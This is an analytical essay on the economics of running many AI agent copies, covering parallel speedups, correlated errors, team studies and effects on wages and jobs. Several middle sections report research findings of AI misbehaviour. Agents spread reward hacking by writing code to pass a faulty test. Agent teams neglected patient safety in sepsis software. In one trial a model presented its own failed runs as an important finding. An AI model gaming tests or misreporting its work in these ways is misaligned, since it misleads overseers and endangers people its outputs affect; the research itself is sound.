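Since May, computing power has stayed expensive for the companies that run models, while some of their customers have paid less. Anthropic relied heavily on expensive short-term contracts, which suggests that it needed more chips than it had. Yet price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, according to Nolan. The cuts were small, at about 3.5 percent of the quarter's revenue, but a company with far more customers than it can serve would normally have no reason to make them. Anthropic may have made them because of competition. In August, Willison (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic's best model was struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived.

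Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, asks whether demand for its products is approaching saturation. A shortage of chips could also explain the slowdown, and one quarter of data isn't enough to tell which it was. Growth of 47 percent a quarter is still 4.7-fold a year, close to the trend that leads to $1 trillion. If revenue keeps growing at that pace and the chips arrive on time, the chips' owners will have to sell agents' work at much lower prices than today's.

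## Do more copies get proportionately more work done?

A thousand copies do a thousand times as much work as one copy only if they have a thousand separate jobs. On a single job, they are less than a thousand times faster because some steps have to wait for others. They can also try the same problem a thousand times, but this helps only if the attempts differ and somebody can tell which one succeeded. When agents work as a team, they spend part of their effort on messages and can adopt one another's mistakes.

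### One job divided among many copies

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and 5 of those hours consist of steps that have to follow one another. A thousand copies can share the other 95 hours and finish them in about six minutes, but the 5 hours remain. The formula for this is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering:

speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N),

where s is the share of the job that must be done in sequence and N is the number of copies. Here it gives

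1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1,000) = 19.6.

If 5% of a task can't be divided among copies, no number of copies can speed it up more than 20 times (1 ÷ 0.05). A hundred copies already make it 16.8 times faster, and adding another 900 raises that only to about 19.6.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the law holds for agents by giving teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks. In one version eighteen of the tasks were independent, and in another sixteen depended on one another. As the law predicts, teams sped up most on the independent tasks and hardly at all on the dependent ones. Even on the independent tasks, with the work assigned in advance, speedups were mostly below the law's limit, which is 3.6-fold for five agents. Of the three models tested, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not measurably below that limit.

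Running each copy faster shortens the sequential steps, which adding copies can't do. By the earlier estimates for a rack running Kimi K2.6, the chips that serve 1,000 copies at 35 tokens per second each could instead serve about 120 copies at 200. If the agents spend all their time generating tokens, the 1,000 slower copies finish the 100-hour job in 5.1 hours, and the 120 faster ones finish it in about one hour.

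Amdahl's law describes how quickly a fixed job gets done. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also discusses Gustafson's law, which describes how extra processors can handle more problems in the same time. A company with a thousand unrelated bugs can give one to each copy and fix them all in roughly the time one takes. The paper treats human judgement as the sequential part of most work with AI, since adding agents doesn't make a person decide any faster.

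### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. The first hundred attempts bring the chance to 63 percent, the second hundred add 23 percentage points, and the third hundred add 9.

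Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how much a weak model can gain from repeated attempts. They tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from public software projects, where automatic tests check whether a fix works. An open DeepSeek model solved 15.9 percent of the problems with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more problems than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the cost.

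Five attempts solved 30 percent of the problems, and 250 attempts solved 56 percent. If every attempt had a 15.9 percent chance of solving any given problem, five attempts would have solved 58 percent, according to the formula. The chance differs from problem to problem and is close to zero for many of them, so all the copies tend to fail on the same ones. An average success rate is therefore a poor predictor of what a thousand copies will achieve.

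Extra attempts also help little unless there is a way to recognise the right answer. Brown and colleagues gave mathematics problems to a small Llama model. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 82.9 percent of problems, and with 10,000 attempts, for 98.4 percent. But when they had to choose one answer without knowing the solution, by majority vote or with a model that rates answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

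With a newer model, the gap between the problems it solves at least once and those it gets right by voting is smaller, but it remains. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) ran an open OpenAI model eight times on each of 50 olympiad problems in a competition and took a vote on the answers. The best run with voting solved 42 problems. According to the organisers, the same model solves about 49 at least once when given 100 tries at each.

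If a test sometimes passes wrong solutions, making more attempts does not make the solutions it accepts more reliable. Suppose 1 percent of attempts are correct and always pass, but the test also passes 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 correct solutions and 99 wrong ones pass. About half of the accepted solutions are therefore wrong, and the proportion would be the same with a million attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false passes limit accuracy however much computing is used. They also found that when accepting a wrong solution does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten. Computer-checked proofs largely avoid the problem because the checker accepts only valid proofs, but someone still has to make sure that the statement being proved is the intended one.

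### Copies that make the same mistake

Voting among copies works if right answers agree and wrong ones scatter, but copies of one model often give the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected about 75,000 answers from open models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For two Qwen models that reason before answering, the rate was 74 to 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, where random wrong choices would match a third of the time, and 19 to 26 percent on a mathematics competition with numerical answers. Turning off reasoning in the same models lowered the rate on every benchmark but also made the models wrong more often, so voting helped about as much either way.

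A standard formula from statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies. If ρ is 0.3, eight copies count as 2.6 votes and a thousand count as 3.3.

The negative correlations that Nitarach reports, on all nineteen problems where the calculation was possible, are an artefact of the estimator. For any mixture of right and wrong answers, it equals −1 ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of attempts, so eight attempts always give −0.143. The results therefore don't show that copies err together less often than chance would predict.

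Voting makes accuracy worse when the copies' most likely answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on hard science questions. If each copy gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, a vote among a thousand copies is almost never right.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In a benchmark of Colombian law, failing models picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026)). A vote among fifteen models got 84.3 percent right, below the best single model's 90.5, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested pairs of open models as judges of true and false claims,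 and found that using models from different families made little difference. With one way of reading the models' internal states, both judges accepted 9.8 percent of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they didn't. With another, the figures were 8.4 and 8.9. Better models make fewer mistakes, but they won't necessarily fix this problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

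Discussion among copies can reduce the variety further. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had up to thirty copies of a small model debate their answers to mathematics problems. With thirty copies, the final answers had as much variety as 1.8 independent answers, compared with about 6 when each copy reconsidered only its own answer. Low variety does no harm if the copies converge on the right answer, but it makes extra copies a poor check on one another.

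### Teams on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, covering six benchmarks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the members had no contact with each other, and in others they debated. The remaining teams had an orchestrator that assigned and combined the work, either with or without direct contact between members. Each team got the same total computing budget as the single agent.

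On financial analysis, teams with an orchestrator scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every type of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Building a wall there takes three short steps, and when agents split those steps, messages between them used up the budget. Averaged over all benchmarks and team types, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than a single agent.

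Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. The evidence for that threshold is weak, because the effect behind it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for having only six benchmarks. The equal budgets matter more for the question of scale, because the study tests whether splitting a fixed amount of computing improves results, whereas an operator with spare chips adds computing with every copy.

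Communication will still become a burden as teams grow. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In the experiments, which went up to nine agents, doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of turns it took. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had up to 32 agents build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, though total tokens kept rising with team size.

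### Teams with more computing

A newer study, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used twelve automatically scored tasks, such as speeding up chip software and writing computer-checked proofs. Wang, Chen and colleagues used 100 agents, running a small Qwen model, in several ways and always kept the best result. Each additional agent added 12 hours of work.

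When the agents worked separately, 50 of them achieved 81 to 100 percent of the improvement that 100 did. A single team of 100 sharing a forum scored lower than a team of 64 on all four tasks where both ran. Ten teams of ten did best overall, beating the single team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent on those four tasks and the separate agents on ten of the twelve tasks. On one proof task, the best separate agent scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

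When agents work separately and the best result is kept, the gains from adding copies level off. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 attempts is 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 is 2.5 above it, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. Each tenfold increase in copies adds less than the one before. Sharing discoveries raises the average score. On a machine-learning task, separate agents averaged 52 points and teams of ten averaged 79, while the expected best score among ten separate agents was only 69.

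Adding a second agent also helped more than lengthening the session. Extending a session from 6 to 12 hours on the same task raised the average score by 0.7 points, but using the extra hours for a second agent raised it by 5.4. The gain from adding agents depends on the task. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents raised the best score by 21 percent on one optimisation problem but did not raise it on another, which involved training a small language model.

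Wang and colleagues' teams of agents did worse when a manager assigned the work, but an orchestrator helped with financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' study. This is probably because financial analysis has distinct parts to assign, while Wang's agents were all trying to improve the same solution.

### Neglected problems and spreading shortcuts

Dividing a job can leave no agent responsible for the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), Claude agents wrote software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders, and each combination of model and setup was run about 30 times.

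With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 and at most 5 for the other two models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and fix it, and these three differences statistically account for 84 percent of the gap. Agents in teams mostly kept to their assigned parts, even when they saw harm that a single agent would have dealt with.

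Review by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write the safety requirements first. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and neglected responsibility explained less of the difference. The experiment was designed so that safety and cost conflicted, and the teams' sepsis programs were also cheaper to run. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a worse choice about safety than of a general loss of skill.

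Contact between agents can also spread bad solutions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which a correct program would fail, and were told not to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated by doing so, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

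Although an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that then saw them in the shared record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents were better at limiting cheating, holding it to 12 percent in the networks after three rounds instead of 30 percent. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

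Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so these rates don't measure how often cheating would start in ordinary work. But the experiments do show how attempts can stop being independent when agents see one another's work. If the test is also faulty, a thousand attempts can all produce versions of the same wrong solution.

### Two large software projects

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had sixteen Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computing. Their 100,000-line compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) identifies the model as Claude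 Opus 4.6.

Nobody actively directed the agents while they worked, but people contributed in other ways. Fanatical Futurist (2026) notes that the $20,000 leaves out Carlini's work on the software that ran the agents, the cost of training the model, and the test suites that compiler engineers had built up over decades. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, one dependency at one point blocked all sixteen agents. They were all trying to make Linux start, and extra agents didn't help until Carlini changed the test setup. The slides also report that the project took two weeks and that the compiler produced less efficient code than GCC, a standard free compiler, did with GCC's optimisations switched off.

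Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that the company behind the coding tool Cursor ran hundreds of agents at once on a single project for weeks, producing over a million lines of code and using trillions of tokens. One result was a web browser called FastRender, which Willison (2026) describes in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* as the work of thousands of parallel agents.

Cursor first let the agents coordinate as equals. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), this failed because agents avoided risky changes and delayed one another by locking shared work. Willison's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) summarises the later design, in which planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished.

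The compiler took about 21,000 tokens per line of code, counting input. Judging by Cursor's totals, its browser took something like a million. The two companies may not have counted the same things, and a browser is a different project, but a gap this large suggests that much of the larger team's effort went into coordination, repeated reading or discarded code. Neither company also gave its job to a single agent, so the projects show that large teams of agents can build large programs, but not how much each additional agent contributed.

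### What copies can do that people can't

Human teams have many of the same difficulties. The software engineer Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from people who are already behind schedule.

Copies avoid most of that delay. An operator can start a hundred of them without recruiting or training anyone. If one agent has spent hours learning how a large program works, the operator can give its context to all hundred copies, and each can continue from there. A human expert can't pass on a day's understanding so completely. When the work is finished, the operator can stop the copies and use the chips for something else.

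This advantage shrinks once the copies work on different things, because they have to exchange their findings as text. The teams of agents in Kim and colleagues' study took 58 to 515 percent more turns than a single agent. Copies also share blind spots, whereas ten engineers hired from different places will probably have different ones.

### Which work scales

Extra copies help most when jobs are separate and each result is easy to check. Doubling the number of copies nearly halves the time needed to translate a million documents or fix thousands of unrelated bugs, as long as there are enough jobs to keep every copy busy.

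Adding copies helps less when the task is to search for a proof, a faster program or a security flaw, because each additional attempt is less likely to find something new. Running many copies can still be worthwhile, since one success may be enough. A large software project benefits from more copies as long as someone can divide the project into parts with their own tests, and one agent or person remains responsible for the whole.

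More copies do little to speed up work in which each step depends on the last, such as tracing a single fault through a program. Research often has this form, which is one reason doubling the number of parallel researchers may not double progress. Copies also add little to judgements nobody can check, such as whether a business strategy will succeed, because a thousand copies may all give the same opinion. If a person has to approve every result, the copies can finish only as much work as that person has time to review.

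## What happens to jobs and wages when workers can be copied?

If an agent can do a task as well as a person, employers won't keep paying the person more than the agent costs. The wage for that task then depends on the price of computing power instead of on how many people have the skill. So far, agents can match people at some tasks but in few whole jobs. US payroll data show no general loss of jobs, although employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen well behind that of other workers their age.

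### The ceiling on wages

Skilled people earn more partly because there aren't enough of them. When firms need more software engineers than they can find, they bid up the pay, and it stays high because training more engineers takes years. A firm that can run an agent instead needs only more chip time. It will compare what the same finished work costs from each, so

highest hourly wage = price of an agent-hour × agent-hours needed for one hour of a person's work.

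Suppose an agent-hour costs $40. If the agent needs 15 minutes for work that takes a person an hour, an employer has no financial reason to pay the person more than $10 for that work. If the agent needs two hours, the limit is $80.

Agents also fail, and somebody has to check what they produce. If failed attempts can simply be thrown away and repeated, each success costs

(price of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

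If an attempt costs $20 and checking it costs $10, each success costs $37.50 at an 80 percent success rate and $150 at a 20 percent rate. At the lower rate, the agent puts no limit on the pay of an engineer who earns $100 an hour, no matter how many copies the chips can run.

The ceiling also takes time to work. Employers have to find out which tasks agents can do and reorganise the rest, and some laws require a licensed person to do the work or sign it off.

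### What an agent costs today

As calculated earlier, the revenue that Li and Bye project for 2027 is about $50 per hour that an agent runs on a leading model. Posted prices give a similar figure. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

An agent that writes 35 tokens per second would get through about 218 turns an hour if every turn were like the median one in the AgentX recordings, which has 142,000 tokens of input, 444 of output and a pause of 3.84 seconds. The table assumes that 96 percent of the input is cached and that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price.

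| | Tokens per hour | Price per million | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 1.2 million | $8.00 | $10 |
| Cached input | 29.7 million | $0.80 | $24 |
| Output | 97,000 | $40.00 | $4 |
| Total | | | $38 |

Input makes up nine tenths of the cost, so agents with short contexts are much cheaper. An agent that takes in 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes costs about $13 an hour, even without caching.

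The price of a finished task matters more than the price of an hour. Anthropic also sells a version of Fable 5.2 that runs 2.5 times as fast at twice the price per token. An hour of continuous writing with that version costs five times as much, but a task costs only twice as much.

In 2025, Epoch AI compared what an engineer and an AI agent would cost for the same task. An engineer might earn $50 to $100 for spending an hour fixing a program. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for such a task, which cost $1 to $10 at $10 per million output tokens. At 35 tokens per second, the agent would take between 48 minutes and 8 hours, so it would save money but little or no time.

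That comparison leaves out the cost of input. If output were only a tenth of the total cost, as in the table, the same task would cost $10 to $100, and the agent might not be cheaper. The tasks in METR's tests probably need less context than the work of the heavy users in AgentX, so the real cost was likely between the two estimates. It will have fallen since then, because on Roodman's average the price of a given level of performance falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $100 task would cost about $8 a year later.

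### Comparative advantage

Economists commonly argue that a worse worker can still be useful alongside a better one because of comparative advantage, a theory David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one has limited time and should spend it where its lead is greatest. On this view, because chips limit how many agents can run, chip owners should use them for the most valuable work and leave the rest to people.

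Suppose there are two kinds of work, chip design and bookkeeping. In an hour, an agent can do $500 worth of chip design or $60 worth of bookkeeping, while a person can do $10 worth of chip design or $30 worth of bookkeeping. The agent is better at both, but if it spends half an hour on bookkeeping that would take a person an hour, it gives up $250 worth of design. As long as there are too few agents to do all the design work, design firms will pay up to $500 for an hour of an agent's time. Bookkeeping clients would pay at most $60, so people do the bookkeeping and earn $30 an hour.

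As the number of agents grows, they do the most valuable design work first, so each further agent-hour of design is worth less. Once it is worth less than $60, owners start renting agents to bookkeeping clients, and a human bookkeeper then competes directly with half an agent-hour.

| Price of an agent-hour | Cost of replacing one hour of bookkeeping | Bookkeeper's hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $30 |
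| $60 | $30 | $30 |
| $20 | $10 | $10 |
| $4 | $2 | $2 |

The bookkeeper is as productive in the last row as in the first, but the wage is lower because computing power has become plentiful enough to use agents for bookkeeping. Better models would lower the wage further if they cut the time an agent needs for the work from thirty minutes to ten.

Some evidence suggests that the most capable models are still near the top of this table. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, SemiAnalysis writers Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, so they built their benchmark around fields such as chip design, finance and law, where they expect the best models to matter most. But the cheapest model that does the work well enough sets the ceiling on a wage, so the high price of the best model protects a bookkeeper only if no cheaper model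 can keep books.

### When computing power can do everything

In the example the wage falls almost to nothing, but it isn't obvious where the fall would stop in a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works this out with a formal model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025).

In the model, people and computers can both do any kind of work, and the two simply add up:

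work done = hours of human labour + computing power used ÷ computing power needed to replicate an hour.

The model makes two assumptions. The first is that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, including running the machines for physical work. For work such as therapy, where patients may prefer a human, Restrepo assumes that enough extra computing makes up for the lack of one, which many readers will doubt. The second assumption is that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit.

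Restrepo then divides work into "bottleneck" work, which the economy needs more of to keep growing, and "supplementary" work, which it doesn't. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, food and new science. Restrepo's tentative examples of supplementary work include crafts, hospitality and the research of academic economists.

In the long run, computers end up in all the bottleneck work, even though comparative advantage suggests they should specialise in some of it and leave the rest to people. If they did specialise, their part could grow every year while the people's part stayed fixed. Because both parts are essential, the next unit of computing power would then be more useful in the people's part. People can still do some bottleneck work alongside computers, or do supplementary work that isn't worth the computing power.

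Once that has happened, the wage is

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to replicate the worker's skill.

If an hour of someone's work saves computing power that could produce $40 of goods elsewhere, the hour is worth $40. People in supplementary work earn less than this calculation would give, because if they earned more, it would be cheaper to use computers instead.

Wages in this model have both a ceiling and a floor. The value of a unit of computing power falls as the supply grows, then levels off above zero, because computers that can do all the essential work can always produce more of everything. The bookkeeper's wage in my example kept falling only because there were just two kinds of work and customers wanted a limited amount of each.

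The formula also implies that general progress in AI needn't lower wages. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for every kind of work, replicating a worker takes half as many units, but each unit produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same. A worker's wage falls when AI improves faster at that worker's tasks than at other tasks.

### Who gets the income

In Restrepo's model, workers as a group earn at least as much after AI as before. Suppose a representative 1 percent of them moved to a zone without AI and produced everything in the old way. They would produce as much there as they used to earn. If the AI economy paid them less than that, their move would raise total output. That can't happen, because a competitive economy already produces as much as it can.

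Their share of the economy still shrinks towards zero, because output grows with the supply of computing power and wages don't. Labour's share can be at most

human computing power ÷ (human computing power + computing power of the chips).

Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain. At the low end, the brains of 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10^25. The world's AI chips at the end of 2025, about 21 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 4 × 10^22 with 8-bit numbers, or 1/1,900 of the human total. If the number of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year, they would match that total after about eight years. Labour could then receive at most half of all income, and five years later the limit would be below 1 percent. An estimate for the brain that is ten times too high or too low shifts these dates by only 2.4 years. The calculation assumes that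 AI can do all work by then, which more chips alone would not ensure.

Nearly everything else would go to the owners of computing power. Restrepo suggests taxing some of that income and paying it out to everyone, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns.

The result about total wages has two weak points. It concerns workers as a group, so accountants could lose a great deal while other workers gain more. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. If production also needs land and energy, people in a zone without AI have to bid for them against the AI economy. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, and shows that wages and rents together would still rise, though people who own no land might not share in that gain.

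Wages could then fall below subsistence, the amount a person needs to live. A worker who earns $40,000 a year might spend $25,000 on housing, food and energy. If data centres and automated factories doubled those prices by bidding them up, the same necessities would cost $50,000. The worker couldn't afford them on the same wage, even if software, advice and entertainment had become almost free. In Hanson's scenario, competition among copies pushes wages down to about subsistence level.

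### Gradual or sudden

The path wages take to their long-run level depends on what limits automation. In one of Restrepo's two cases, AI can already do a task, but computing power is too scarce to use it there. As computing power grows, computers take over the easiest tasks first, workers move to harder ones, and total wages rise throughout. When computers start doing one of an occupation's tasks, its pay falls gradually for a while.

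In the other case, computing power is plentiful but the algorithms are missing. A task switches to computers as soon as a model can do it. Workers whose tasks models can't yet do earn a large scarcity premium. They lose all of it when a model learns the last task that only they could do, and no other work that uses their skill is left for them. This case would be harder on workers than the first, because the losses are sudden and nobody knows who will be affected next.

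### Can agents replace people yet?

Both cases assume that AI can do a task as well as a person, and tests of realistic work show that this is still true of only a minority of tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. The trial had eleven tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Graders used the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

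Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind that average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens for 22 percent of the runs to return an answer, and presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite being given many examples of Epoch AI's style. Models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

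*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November with newer models. Again, none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

These are small trials at one research organisation, whose staff know exactly what they want. They also make progress look slower than it is, because tasks are dropped from the test once models pass them, leaving only those that models fail. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The charting task resembles Restrepo's sudden case, since a better model, rather than cheaper computing, moved the work from people to AI.

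The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often human evaluators judged an agent's work on a benchmark of freelance projects to be at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Opus 4.8 has since reached 8.3 percent and Fable 5 15.8 percent, partly because the software around the models improved.

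An agent that succeeds on 15.8 percent of projects saves money only if trying it and checking its work cost little. For a project that a customer would otherwise pay a person $600 to do, trying an agent first saves about $95 on average, before those costs. If the attempt and the check together cost more than that, it is cheaper to hire the person straight away.

AI does much better on other tests. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from many occupations, GPT-5.2 matched industry experts, yet Epoch AI noted that the economic effects remained muted. Hong and colleagues offer some reasons for such gaps between test results and economic effects. Benchmarks often include only work that is easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for them. In a real job, the worker also has to find out what the task is.

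### From agents to jobs

Li and Bye estimate that the chips expected by the end of 2027 could run enough agents on the best models to work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Many of those agents may have no work they can do well, and others will do work that nobody would have paid a person for, so the estimate is not a forecast of jobs lost.

Even where agents do take over human work, the effect on jobs can go either way:

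human hours needed = number of projects customers buy × human hours per project.

Suppose a project takes an engineer 10 hours at $60 an hour, or $600 in total. With an agent that costs $50, the engineer needs only 4 hours to correct and finish the work, so the project costs

$50 + 4 × $60 = $290.

If customers buy as many projects as before, the engineers work 60 percent fewer hours. If the lower price leads customers to buy 2.5 times as many, the engineers work as much as they did before, and any further increase creates jobs. Sales reach 2.5 times their old level only if each 1 percent fall in price raises them by about 1.3 percent. Demand for software might respond that strongly, but few companies will want 2.5 times as many tax returns.

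The wage ceiling doesn't apply to the engineer's remaining 4 hours of work until the agent can do that part too. Employment in an occupation can therefore hold steady or grow while agents take over most of its tasks, then drop once they can do the rest.

### Employment so far

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time US employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect and divided them into five groups.

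Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent, so there is no sign of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Compared with the less exposed workers, the exposed ones were

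1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19 percent

below where they would have been if they had kept pace. The same gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers in the exposed occupations show nothing comparable.

The number of jobs involved is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would amount to at most

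0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 1.2 percent

of the jobs these firms had in 2022.

Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off those they had. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others that found signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

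The strongest reason to suspect that AI caused the decline is that it varies with how people use AI. Using Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations where Claude mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but showed no similar decline in the second, where employment of workers over 40 tended to rise. One possible explanation is that models are good at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate offers, and less good at what people learn on the job.

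According to Fortune (2026), Google economists blamed interest rates instead, since exposed industries might suffer more when borrowing becomes expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing occupations alike in the relevant respect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind that in the least exposed fifth.

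| Differences between occupations taken into account | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Working from home | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which has kept widening long after they peaked. Education explains about half, and what remains in the last row is small enough to be chance. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the full gap overstates AI's effect. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree suggests that education doesn't explain all of it.

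The timing also raises doubts. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers found similar falls in hiring in the US and the UK starting in 2022. That is early for an effect of AI, since ChatGPT came out at the end of November that year. The gap is also larger in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline.

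Fewer young people are employed, but base pay has hardly changed. If agents already capped the wages of junior programmers, one would expect their pay to fall too, but employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, and a firm that finds an agent cheaper than a graduate can leave the post unfilled.

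## Would many more AI workers make the economy grow much faster?

If agents could do every kind of work, output might grow by tens of percent a year, because the economy could build its own workers. But as long as some essential work still needs people, that work limits how fast everything else can expand. Forecasts range from less than 2 percent of extra US output over a decade to more than 30 percent growth in world output every year. In software, where agents are most advanced, programmers write far more code but release only moderately more software.

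### Labour that an economy can build

A standard production function shows why buildable labour would matter so much:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

K is capital, such as buildings and machines, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponents reflect workers' share of income, which is roughly two thirds.

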